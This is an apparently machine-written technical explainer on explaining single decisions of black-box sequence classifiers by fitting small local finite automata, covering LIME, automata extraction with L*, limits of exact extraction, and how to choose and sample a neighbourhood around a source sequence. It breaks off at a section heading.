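# Explaining one decision of a black-box sequence classifier with a locally fitted finite automaton

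## What a local automaton explanation is

A local automaton explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine-learning model that classifies sequences, such as sentences, event logs or traces of running programs. An analyst queries the model on many sequences close to the one whose label needs explaining, the *source sequence*, then fits a small finite automaton to the answers and looks for the reason in the automaton instead of the model. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a few states, and ends with a yes or a no. The explanation is local because the automaton only has to match the model near the source sequence.

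The analyst treats the model as a black box, using the output it returns for any given input but not its internals. This is often necessary because many models are available only through a commercial interface. It also means that the same procedure works on a recurrent neural network (a network that reads its input step by step and keeps a hidden state between steps), a transformer, or a set of hand-written rules.

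### The automaton

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts, usually written M = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q, a finite set of states;
- Σ, the alphabet, a finite set of symbols;
- δ, the transition function, which assigns exactly one next state to every pair of a state and a symbol;
- q₀, the start state, a member of Q;
- F, the accepting states, a subset of Q.

Given a sequence w₁w₂…wₙ, the automaton starts in q₀ and moves to qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, wᵢ) at each step. This list of states is its run. The automaton accepts the sequence if the last state qₙ is in F and rejects it otherwise. A set of sequences is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those sequences. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) defines a DFA with *at most* one next state for each state and symbol, so a run can get stuck. Adding a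 rejecting state as the target of every missing transition turns that definition into this one.

For a concrete run, take a sentence from Liu and Zhang (2022), in *REX*: "Bob is not a bad boy", which a sentiment classifier labelled positive. The symbols are words, and a hand-made automaton with three states will do:

| State | on "not" | on "bad" | on any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
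| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (accepting) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Bob" and "is" leave the automaton in state 0. "Not" moves it to state 1, "a" leaves it there, "bad" moves it to state 2, and "boy" leaves it there. The run is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, and the automaton accepts the sentence. It rejects "Bob is a bad boy" because it never leaves state 0. Its language is the set of all sentences in which "not" comes somewhere before "bad". A person can put the meaning of each state into words. State 1, for instance, means "there has been a *not*, and no *bad* since".

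Researchers disagree somewhat about whether automata are readable in general. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Verwer and colleagues, 2016) points out that people can draw an automaton as a graph, check each step of a run by hand, and see repetition as a loop. It adds that interpretability is not built into the model, because it depends on what the reader wants from it. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) is more critical and argues that a DFA describes how to compute a language rather than what the language is. This objection has little force for an automaton with three states but is hard to answer for one with three hundred, which is the main reason for wanting the automaton small.

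### Surrogates, global and local

An automaton used this way is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of a more complicated one. The black box supplies the surrogate's training labels. If the black box labels a rude sentence polite, a good surrogate does too, because the aim is to describe the black box, including its mistakes. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of sequences in a stated set on which the surrogate and the black box agree.

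A local surrogate has to agree with the black box only in a neighbourhood of one input, while a global surrogate has to agree on all inputs. Researchers have long used DFAs as global surrogates for recurrent networks, but Liu and Zhang complain that the results can be very large, slow to produce, and often limited to toy networks. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that shrinking the region allows either higher fidelity at the same complexity or the same fidelity with a simpler surrogate. However, a smaller region also means that the surrogate covers fewer inputs, and one that is right only at a single point is useless even though it is perfectly faithful there.

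The size of the region can also change the content of the explanation, whether the local model is an automaton or a linear classifier. In one experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues imitated a small neural network with logistic regression, a linear classifier, in circles of different radius around the same input. The first feature had a positive weight in the widest circle and a negative weight in the narrower ones, so its apparent effect reversed although the model and input stayed the same. Much the same group argue in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) that the neighbourhood controls the meaning of the explanation, and that researchers have been vague about which neighbourhood they want.

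### The pattern set by LIME

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016).

The program makes perturbed copies of the text by keeping a random subset of its words and dropping the rest. It queries the black box f on each copy z and records the probability of the class in question. Each copy gets a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x:

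π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ sets how fast the weight drops. Then the program fits a linear model g, which gives each word a number and adds up the numbers of the words present. The fit makes the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies as small as it can, where z′ is the list of which words z contains. A cap K on the number of words with a non-zero weight keeps the result short. What the user finally reads is those K words and their weights.

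A local explanation can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the weights fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header that have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

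They also described two limits. If the black box is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A representation can also be too poor to express what the model does. Their example is a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent image patches can explain. The same problem arises with sequences.

### What a list of words leaves out

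LIME represents a text as a list of which words are present, so "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" have the same representation, as do "very good" and "very, very good". LIME's perturbations only delete words, so it never queries the model on anything longer than the original.

Liu and Zhang found that LIME gave high positive weights to both "not" and "bad" in "Bob is not a bad boy". A reader who trusts those weights will expect "Bob is a bad boy" to be classified as positive too, which is absurd. They found the same fault in Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words sufficient for the label. Anchors explained both the positive label of "He never fails in any exam" and the negative label of "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" by the presence of "never" and "fails".

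Their remedy, REX, adds statements about position to the vocabulary, such as "*never* comes right before *fails*", and perturbs the input by swapping words as well as deleting them. On a recurrent sentiment classifier, these changes raised the coverage of Anchors from 5.1% to 12.3% of inputs and its precision from 93.5% to 95.8%. On an anomaly detector for heart signals, they raised coverage from 4.6% to 8.7% but lowered precision from 99.3% to 93.5%.

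REX limits each statement to two features, but an automaton has no such limit. Its states can record that three things happened in a certain order, that a symbol has occurred at least twice, or that the number of occurrences so far is even. It also reads one symbol at a time, so it can classify sequences of any length. Unlike LIME, however, a DFA can't show that one word mattered more than another, because it only accepts or rejects.

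### From a generator to a yes/no classifier

A DFA either accepts or rejects a sequence, so the black box's output must also be binary. If there are several classes, one usually keeps the label that needs explaining and groups all the others together. Cuartas Granada and colleagues do this with automata, and LIME explains each class separately for much the same reason.

A generative model, such as a chatbot, returns text rather than a label, but a yes/no test on that text can turn the model into a classifier of prompts. Let G be the generator and T the test, for example "the reply contains an e-mail address" or "the reply is a refusal". Then the classifier f(x) = T(G(x)) accepts a prompt x exactly when the reply to x passes the test. Ghosh and Neider similarly attach a binary classifier to the output of their recurrent networks. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) mentions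 earlier work that combined language models with automata or regular expressions to look for memorised text, bias and toxicity.

Most generators pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass the test once and fail it the next time, but a DFA needs one fixed label per sequence. The analyst therefore has to switch the randomness off, or draw several replies and take the majority label. The automaton also explains the generator and the test together, not the generator alone. If the test wrongly labels a polite apology as a refusal, the automaton will explain that wrong label in terms of prompts, because it reads only prompts and the replies affect it only through the test.

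### The two parent methods, and a running example

A local automaton explanation combines two older lines of work, local surrogate explanation and automata extraction. Local surrogate methods, of which LIME is the standard example, query a black box around one input and fit a simple model to the results. Automata extraction provides the type of model, a finite automaton, and the algorithms for learning it. Most work on extraction is global. For instance, *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) extracts DFAs from recurrent networks trained on regular languages. No method for combining the two has become standard, but two published systems come close.

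Ghosh and Neider explain a network inside a region that the user describes, such as "sequences that contain a b". They chose this over the neighborhood of one input because, in their view, what counts as near a sequence depends on the application. Their explanations are formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "next". They compared these formulas with DFAs from an existing learner, which they adapted to handle regions. One network had learned to accept sequences over a, b and c that contain an a. For the region "contains a b", a DFA with four states is enough, but the learner's DFAs averaged 27.3 states and 98.5% accuracy, while the formulas were short and fully accurate. Restricting the region therefore does not by itself keep an automaton small. It is less clear how much this result counts against automata, because the same learner ran out of time with about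 81 states when the region was empty and a single rejecting state would have been correct. This suggests that the adaptation caused part of the problem.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use register automata, which are finite automata with a few memory cells for values, to handle sequences of numbers. They use the classifier only to label sequences. Their introductory example is an automaton for the neighbourhood of one series of share prices, which is very nearly the local method, but their general procedure samples from a distribution over inputs at large. Their measured results come from this broader setting. On images of handwritten digits converted to sequences of brightness values, an automaton with four states and one register distinguished the digit 1 from other digits with 95.37% accuracy, compared with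 98.63% for a recurrent network.

A much smaller example can show the whole method. The alphabet has two symbols, a and b. The black box accepts a sequence when it has more a's than b's, so it accepts aab and rejects b, ab and the empty sequence. The explainer does not know this rule and can only ask the black box for labels. The source sequence is **aabab**, which the black box accepts because it has three a's and two b's.

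The rule is deliberately hard for automata to express. A linear model could express it exactly if its features were letter counts, with weight +1 for a and −1 for b. LIME's list of present symbols is not enough, since aabab and abb both contain an a and a b, but only aabab is accepted. No DFA can express the rule for sequences of every length, because the lead of one letter over the other can grow without limit and a DFA has only finitely many states. Close to aabab the lead stays small, so a small automaton may be able to express the rule there.

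The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the neighbourhood: decide which sequences count as close to aabab, by some measure of distance, and how to sample them.
2. Ask the black box for the label of each sampled sequence.
3. Fit a small DFA to the labels, for example with L*, an algorithm that learns automata by asking questions.
4. Estimate the DFA's fidelity on fresh sequences from the same neighbourhood, with a bound on the error.
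5. Work out which positions of aabab settle the DFA's verdict.
6. Check the conditions of interest on the DFA, and put any violation to the black box before believing it.

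## Why one exact automaton for the whole network is impractical

The six steps produce a new automaton for every decision that needs explaining. A single automaton that agreed with the black box on every sequence would be more useful, because it would explain all the decisions at once, without the need to choose a neighbourhood. But an exact automaton may not exist, and if it does, it may be too large to read or take too long to learn. There is also no general way to check that a proposed automaton is exact.

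### A language that no DFA accepts exactly

No DFA can apply the running example's rule, more a's than b's, to sequences of every length. To prove this, take a run of i a's and a longer run of k a's, so that i < k, and append i b's to each:

- aⁱbⁱ has as many a's as b's, so the black box rejects it.
- aᵏbⁱ has more a's than b's, so the black box accepts it.

If a DFA were in the same state after aⁱ as after aᵏ, it would also end in the same state after reading the i b's that follow. It would then classify both sequences the same way, and one classification would be wrong. An exact DFA would therefore need a separate state for every possible number of a's, including zero, which is impossible because a DFA has finitely many states.

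The argument applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation gives both the same label. According to the theorem, a language is regular exactly when prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest exact DFA then has one state per class.

Neural networks can learn such languages, at least approximately. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained a GRU and an LSTM, two common types of recurrent network, to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. The same proof, with opening parentheses in place of a's, shows that this language isn't regular. Both networks correctly labelled all of their roughly 44,600 training sequences, which had parentheses nested up to 11 deep. The extraction then produced a series of DFAs, each correct up to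 some nesting depth. Each counterexample raised that depth by one, until it reached eight. The final DFAs agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training sequences, so an automaton can be very accurate without being exact.

In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) cite earlier results showing that some recurrent architectures can count. A DFA may therefore be unable to represent what the network has learned, and the extraction could refine its answer forever.

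### Nobody can check equivalence in general

No algorithm can check, for every recurrent network and every DFA, whether the two accept exactly the same sequences. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every recurrent network, whether the network accepts any sequence at all. A DFA with a single rejecting state accepts nothing, so a network is equivalent to it exactly when the network also accepts nothing. A general algorithm for checking equivalence would therefore also decide whether a network accepts any sequence, which the theorem rules out.

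The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which pick their next state at random, with probabilities fixed by the current state and symbol. Such an automaton accepts a sequence if the chance of ending in an accepting state reaches some threshold, such as one half. One of Bollig's examples has two states. The symbol α leads to the accepting state with probability 1/3 from either state, and β swaps the two states. After an α and then k β's, the chance of being in the accepting state is 1/3 if k is even and 2/3 if k is odd. A recurrent network can store the probability of each automaton state in its hidden state and update it with every symbol, so it can imitate any probabilistic automaton. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any sequence at all, so no algorithm can decide this for recurrent networks either.

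The theorem applies to Elman networks with rational weights, which are a simple type of recurrent network. Their hidden layer applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their output goes through a sigmoid, and the network accepts a sequence if the result is above one half. The theorem also assumes that the networks compute without any rounding and that sequences can be of any length.

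Real computers round numbers, so a recurrent network with 50 hidden values of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ different hidden states. Strictly speaking, such a network is a finite automaton, so its language is regular and equivalence is decidable in principle. This is little help in practice, because 2¹⁶⁰⁰ has 482 digits. The count doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, which has access to the whole input, so its working memory grows with the length of the sequence.

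Someone who can only query the model faces a worse problem, which doesn't depend on exact arithmetic. After any finite number of queries, the black box could still differ from the DFA on a longer, untested sequence. Only a known limit on the number of states in the black box would rule this out. Bollig expects most non-trivial questions about recurrent networks to be undecidable too, and recommends looking for suitable restrictions, such as a narrower class of networks or a coarser description of them.

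### Exact automata can be enormous

Some regular languages that take one line to describe need very large DFAs. One that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used as a test contains the sequences of 0s and 1s whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. Any symbol could be the last, so a DFA has to keep track of the last five symbols, which have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. None of the 32 states can be merged, because any two combinations differ in some position, and adding the right number of symbols makes that position the fifth from the end. For the twentieth symbol from the end, the smallest exact DFA has 2²⁰ states, more than a million.

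In one experiment, an LSTM learned the fifth-from-the-end language with 99% accuracy, but when extraction reached its ten-second limit, the DFA had 28 states and agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of the test sequences.

*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build an exact automaton from the weights of a feed-forward network, which turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another without any loops. The automaton reads the digits of the network's inputs and outputs, not a sequence of words or events.

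1. Write every input and output in binary with its sign, so that 12 becomes +1100.000…, and place the numbers under one another with their points aligned. The automaton reads this block column by column, and each column counts as one symbol.
2. Build a small automaton for each basic operation. One checks that a row is the sum of certain other rows, another that a row is a fixed multiple of another, and a third that a row is the ReLU of another. The ReLU automaton, for instance, has to check that the output is zero if the input is negative and equal to the input otherwise.
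3. Combine these automata into one for each node of the network, then one for each layer, and finally one for the whole network.

The finished automaton accepts a block of digits exactly when the output rows contain what the network computes from the input rows. Because the digits after the point can go on forever, it has to be a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite sequences and accepts those on which it can visit accepting states infinitely often.

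The number of states is at most 2^O(‖N‖), where ‖N‖ is roughly the number of bits needed to write down all the network's weights. For a network with 1,000 eight-bit weights, ‖N‖ is about 8,000, and it appears in the exponent. A cleverer construction is unlikely to avoid this exponential growth. Checking whether an automaton of this type accepts anything takes time linear in the number of states, and that check can settle whether some permitted input leads to a specified kind of output. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. If one could always build small automata quickly, P would equal NP. Sälzer and colleagues call their approach "conceptual rather than practical" and leave open how far it extends to other kinds of network.

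### Queries and time

In practice, researchers settle for learning an automaton from the network's outputs and stopping when it seems good enough. Much of the later work followed the approach of a 2018 paper by Weiss and colleagues, which used the L* algorithm. L* learns a DFA by asking a teacher to label single sequences (membership queries) and to judge whether each DFA it proposes is correct (equivalence queries). When a proposed DFA is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

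Running a trained network on a sequence answers a membership query, but it doesn't show whether a proposed DFA matches the network. Weiss and colleagues therefore divided the network's hidden states into regions and treated each region as a state of a rougher automaton. They explored this automaton and the proposed DFA in parallel. Whenever the two classified a sequence differently, they ran the network on it to get the correct label. If the DFA was wrong, they gave the sequence to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. The procedure ended when the two automata matched, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the DFA matches the network.

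This worked well on small regular languages. A common benchmark is the seven Tomita grammars, languages over 0 and 1 whose smallest DFAs have at most five states. The method recovered each of them from a trained GRU in under two seconds. For networks trained on random ten-state DFAs over three letters, most of the extracted DFAs had ten or eleven states, though one had 155. On average, they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, even sequences of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which cuts each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states from the same networks.

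The results were much worse for an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses over an alphabet of 38 characters. The network labelled all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly, but within seconds the extraction found strings that the network got wrong, such as "25.net", which it accepted despite the missing @. After 178 seconds L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random, and the next refinement used up the rest of the 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues suspect that what the network had learned was too complicated for any small DFA to represent. L* does not tolerate noise, so every odd mistake a network makes can add states to the automaton.

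More time doesn't help much in such cases. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues ran the extraction on 40 networks that had imperfectly learned random DFAs with ten states and ten letters, and accuracy rose only slightly as they raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but a single refinement of the DFA could take up to 314 seconds because L* needed many more labels before it could produce a new DFA.

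A large alphabet makes the problem worse. L* must find the next state for every state-symbol pair, which takes at least one membership query per pair. A DFA with 134 states over 38 characters has 5,092 pairs. A DFA with only ten states over a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 500,000, and a language classifier might well need more than ten states.

The method also relies on the network's hidden states, which are not available for a black box. One alternative is to test each proposed DFA on random sequences. This was enough for the Tomita grammars and took about ten seconds per grammar. But on balanced parentheses, Weiss and colleagues found that random testing reached only nesting depth two for the GRU and three for the LSTM, with 87% and 94% accuracy on the training sequences. A random string of letters and parentheses with deep nesting is almost never balanced, so the sampler rarely produced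 the sequences that would have exposed the errors.

### Results for transformers and newer recurrent networks

A transformer carries no hidden state from one symbol to the next, so there are no regions of hidden states to turn into the states of an automaton. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore first trained a recurrent network to imitate both a transformer's labels and the internal vector from which the transformer computes each label. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. This procedure needs access to the transformer's internal vectors, although they describe the transformer as a black box.

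They tested small BERT-type transformers on 16 regular languages, mostly over two symbols. The DFA agreed with the transformer on every test sequence for eight of the languages, and on at least 95% of sequences for another four. For the remaining four, agreement was between 69% and 76%. These four all require counting in cycles, for example to check whether a binary number is divisible by three. The transformers had failed to learn them and were right only about half the time.

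The automata for the harder languages were also large. A DFA needs only three states to check divisibility by three, one for each remainder, but the extracted ones had around 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformers had memorised particular sequences instead of finding the simple rule. That is plausible, but some of the extra states may come from the intermediate recurrent network from which the DFAs were extracted. The result on parity, where the label depends on whether a count is odd or even, suggests that this intermediate step can go badly wrong. The recurrent network matched the transformer on only half of the sequences, yet the DFA extracted from it matched the transformer on 99.6%, probably by accident.

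Wickramasinghe and colleagues got more encouraging results for recurrent networks. They trained small LSTMs and GRUs, with 16 hidden values each, on 27 regular languages over two or three symbols. The DFAs had between 2 and 45 states. For 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, the DFA agreed with the network on all the test sequences, which covered every sequence of up to 15 symbols for the two-symbol alphabet and up to 10 for the three-symbol one.

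These experiments support global extraction when a network has learned a small regular language. In the extended study of 180 networks by Weiss and colleagues, the DFA was perfectly accurate in every setting where the networks had perfect test accuracy. Extraction can also work when the network has learned a different language from the intended one. One of the LSTMs trained by Wickramasinghe and colleagues was only 83% accurate on its language, but a four-state DFA reproduced all its answers on the test sequences, including the wrong ones. Such an automaton is worth using when it can be extracted, because it covers every input and can still explain single decisions. A failed extraction can also be useful. For the e-mail network, it exposed errors that 2,000 test examples had missed.

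However, all these successes come from networks trained on regular languages with very few symbols. A sentiment classifier or a chatbot with a refusal test has a vocabulary of many thousands of words, and there is no particular reason to think that an automaton with a few dozen states could reproduce all of its behaviour.

### What a bounded neighbourhood changes

If the alphabet is finite and sequences in the neighbourhood have a maximum length, the neighbourhood is a finite set, so a DFA that labels it exactly always exists. One such DFA has a state for every prefix of a sequence in the set, including the empty prefix and the complete sequences, plus an extra rejecting state. Each symbol leads from a prefix to the prefix one symbol longer if that prefix has a state, and to the rejecting state otherwise. The accepting states are those for the complete sequences that the black box accepts.

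The sequence in the running example, aabab, has five letters, so we consider all sequences of at most five letters. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 of them, so the construction gives 64 states. Equivalence also becomes easy to check, because we can run the black box on all 63 sequences and compare its labels with the DFA's.

A DFA with 64 states for 63 sequences is a lookup table, and a reader would learn little from it. A DFA with only seven states also labels all 63 sequences correctly. It has one state for each lead of a's over b's from −3 to +3, accepts when the lead is positive, and stays at −3 or +3 once it gets there. This is safe because at most two of the five letters remain by then, too few to bring the lead back to zero. The DFA fails on some longer sequences, such as aaabbb, which it accepts although the a's and b's are equal in number.

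The DFA for the language of the twentieth symbol from the end shrinks even more. If every sequence in the neighbourhood has exactly 25 symbols, the twentieth from the end is the sixth from the start. A DFA can count to the sixth symbol and read it, which takes eight states instead of more than a million.

A finite neighbourhood can still be too big to check in full. Replacing any three words of a twenty-word sentence with others from a 50,000-word vocabulary gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ sentences. For text, the analyst therefore usually has to sample, which gives an estimate of how often the automaton agrees with the classifier instead of a proof.

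A bounded neighbourhood does not guarantee a small DFA either. The 63 sequences can be labelled in 2⁶³ ways. An eight-state DFA over two letters has 16 transitions, each with eight possible targets, and each state either accepts or rejects. There are therefore at most 8¹⁶ × 2⁸ = 2⁵⁶ such DFAs, so at most one labelling in 128 has an exact DFA with eight states or fewer. The majority rule is one of these because it follows a simple pattern. For a real black box, whether a small DFA exists depends on how regular its behaviour is near the source sequence, and finding the smallest one is itself computationally hard.

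## Choosing the neighbourhood of the source sequence

The neighbourhood determines what the explanation means, so the analyst has to choose it first. Poyiadzi and colleagues call "local" a loose term, because closeness can be defined by geometry, by meaning, or however the user chooses.

In their other paper, Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six local explainers and found no agreement on which neighbours to use. They also used LIME and KernelSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among its features, to explain the same prediction by a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). The two explanations conflicted, and a user would have no way to tell which to believe.

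For sequences, the analyst has to settle the alphabet, the distance, the radius, the permitted substitutes and the sampling weights.

### The alphabet

The alphabet determines what counts as one change. A sentence can be a sequence of characters, words, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Replacing "bad" with "unpleasant" is one change in words but many in characters. An event log is usually a sequence of event types, such as "login" or "payment".

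Merging words into classes shrinks the alphabet, which reduces the number of neighbours and makes the DFA more readable. With N for negations, B for negative adjectives and O for everything else, "Bob is not a bad boy" becomes OONOBO. But the black box takes words as input, so the analyst has to replace the classes with real words before each query. The DFA also gives the same label to all sentences with the same string of classes, so it will be wrong about some of them if the black box labels them differently.

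Grouping words into classes can hide a classifier's faults. *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) describes a random forest that labelled the restaurant review "fries are n't worth coming back" positive. Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the label, so the model handled "not" correctly in this review and failed only on "n't". A single class for all negations would have hidden this fault. A quick precaution is to swap words within each class, query the black box again, and split any class in which the label changes.

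### Distance and radius

The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, so it also works for sequences of different lengths. Sequences of numbers need another measure, such as how much each value changes. The sequences within a chosen distance r of the source form a ball of radius r.

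Six sequences lie within Hamming distance 1 of aabab, and the black box accepts three of them:

| Sequence | Position changed | a's | b's | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aabab | none | 3 | 2 | accept |
| babab | 1 | 2 | 3 | reject |
| abbab | 2 | 2 | 3 | reject |
| aaaab | 3 | 4 | 1 | accept |
| aabbb | 4 | 2 | 3 | reject |
| aabaa | 5 | 4 | 1 | accept |

Radius 2 adds ten more sequences. In six of them, one a has become b and one b has become a, which leaves three a's. Another is aaaaa. The black box accepts these seven and rejects the other three, in which two a's have become b's. In total, it accepts 10 of the 16 sequences.

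Edit distance 1 gives 17 sequences: the six in the table, four deletions (abab, aaab, aabb and aaba) and seven insertions (aaabab, aabaab, aababa, baabab, ababab, aabbab and aababb). There are only four deletions because removing either of the first two a's gives abab. The black box accepts eight of the 17.

Hamming distance and edit distance can support different explanations. Every sequence in a Hamming ball around aabab has five letters, so no query in the ball can distinguish "more a's than b's" from "at least three a's", however large the radius. The edit-distance ball contains baabab, which has three a's and three b's. The black box rejects it, which rules out "at least three a's".

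Hamming distance suits sequences whose length never varies, such as a form with a fixed number of fields. For text, it excludes some of the most useful comparisons. Deleting "not" from "Bob is not a bad boy" gives "Bob is a bad boy", but the two sentences have different lengths, so no Hamming ball contains both.

The radius must be large enough for the neighbourhood to contain sequences with both labels. If the source were aaaaa, every sequence within Hamming distance 2 would still have at least three a's, and a one-state DFA that accepts everything would fit perfectly. This would show that no two substitutions can reverse the decision, but it would not explain the decision. The first rejections appear at distance 3.

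### How fast the ball grows

To build a sequence at Hamming distance exactly k from a source of length n, choose k of the n positions and put one of the other |Σ| − 1 symbols in each. The ball of radius r therefore contains

Σₖ₌₀ʳ C(n, k) · (|Σ| − 1)ᵏ

sequences, where the first Σ is a sum and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For aabab and radius 2, this is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16.

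For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, radius 1 gives 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 neighbours besides the source. Radius 2 adds about 475 billion. The usual remedy is to permit only a short list of substitutes at each position. If every position has m substitutes, m replaces |Σ| − 1 in the formula. With five substitutes per position, radius 2 gives 1 + 100 + 4,750 = 4,851 sequences, few enough to query them all.

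The list of substitutes also limits what the explanation covers. If "bad" can only be replaced by "awful", "poor" or another synonym, the queries test whether the label stays the same after rewording, and the answers used to fit the DFA provide no evidence about "good". Opposites are more useful for finding changes that would reverse the decision.

Of the 4,851 sequences in the ball, 4,750 (97.9%) are at distance exactly 2, so a uniform sample of 200 would contain about four sequences with a single change. The single-change neighbours matter most for explaining the decision, but a DFA could be wrong about all 100 of them and still agree with the black box on 97.9% of the ball.

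### Weights that fall with distance

One solution is to sample near sequences more often than distant ones. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do this for inputs made of yes/no features. They draw a neighbour z of the source x with probability proportional to

exp(−σ · d(x, z))

where d is the Hamming distance and σ controls how local the sample is. (LIME's σ works the other way round: a larger value there means a wider neighbourhood.) With σ = 0, all sequences are equally likely. In the ball of 4,851 sequences, the weights have this effect:

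| σ | Source itself | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 13.3% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 41.4% | 36.0% |

The right σ depends on the number of substitutes, m, for each position. Without a radius, each position changes independently with probability m·e^(−σ) / (1 + m·e^(−σ)). With two letters, m is 1, so σ = 2 changes each position about 12% of the time. With 49,999 substitutes, the same σ changes each position more than 99.9% of the time, so the sampled texts share almost nothing with the source. Keeping half of the tokens on average requires a σ of about 10.8. It is often simpler to choose a probability for each distance, draw a distance, and then pick the positions and substitutes at random.

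LIME fits its model by minimising a sum of errors, weighted so that samples farther from the source count less. L* has no such sum to weight, so when it is used to learn the DFA, test sequences farther from the source have to be sampled less often.

Locality also affects how well an overall error rate applies to the explanation. Suppose the explanation for aabab is that its three a's determine the classification. The relevant neighbours are then those that keep the three a's, and the DFA's errors may be concentrated among them. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for linear surrogates with k features that match the black box at the source, the error rate among such neighbours is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the overall rate. For five features, this factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

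The proof's main step also works for a DFA over two letters, provided that the DFA gives the source the same label as the black box and that the kept positions determine the DFA's label. A random neighbour keeps k given positions with probability (1 + e^(−σ))⁻ᵏ, so dividing the DFA's error rate over all neighbours by this probability gives an upper bound on its error rate among neighbours that keep those positions. If the DFA is wrong on 2% of all neighbours and the explanation keeps three positions, the black box could assign a different label to up to 16% of the matching neighbours when σ = 0, and up to 2.9% when σ = 2.

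### An automaton that recognises the neighbourhood

A DFA can also recognise the neighbourhood itself. It ignores the black box's labels and accepts exactly the sequences in a Hamming ball. Each state is a pair (i, e), where i is the number of symbols read so far and e the number of changes found. For a source w₁…wₙ:

- The start state is (0, 0).
- If the next symbol is wᵢ₊₁, the DFA moves from (i, e) to (i + 1, e).
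- If it is a permitted substitute and e < r, the DFA moves to (i + 1, e + 1).
- In every other case, including any symbol after the n-th, it moves to a sink, a rejecting state that it never leaves.
- The accepting states are (n, 0), …, (n, r).

For aabab and radius 1, the DFA accepts babab with the run (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1). It sends bbbab to the sink at the second letter, which is the second change from aabab.

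There are at most (n + 1)(r + 1) states plus the sink. This bound is 13 for aabab with radius 1 and 64 for 20 tokens with radius 2, even if the ball contains 475 billion sequences. A larger vocabulary adds transitions but no states.

Edit distance is harder because a mismatch has several possible causes. Suppose the DFA has read "ab" and the source is "aabab". The b may be a substitute for the second a, an insertion, or the source's third letter after the second a was deleted. Which one is correct depends on the rest of the sequence, so the DFA has to keep a set of pairs (i, e), one for each possibility that is still open.

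The sets stay small when the radius r is small. After j symbols, the position in the source must be within r of j, so at most 2r + 1 positions are possible. For each position, the DFA needs to record only the smallest number of changes. For a fixed radius, the number of states therefore grows linearly with the length of the source, but it rises quickly with the radius. The smallest DFA for the 17 sequences within edit distance 1 of aabab has 19 states including the sink, compared with 11 for the six sequences within Hamming distance 1.

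These automata are also useful for sampling. There are 12 ways to insert a letter into aabab, but they produce only seven different sequences, and three of the 12 produce aaabab. Random edits therefore produce some neighbours more often than others. A DFA has exactly one run per sequence, so counting the paths to its accepting states counts each neighbour once, and the analyst can use these counts to sample every neighbour with equal probability.

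### Sampling around the point where the label changes

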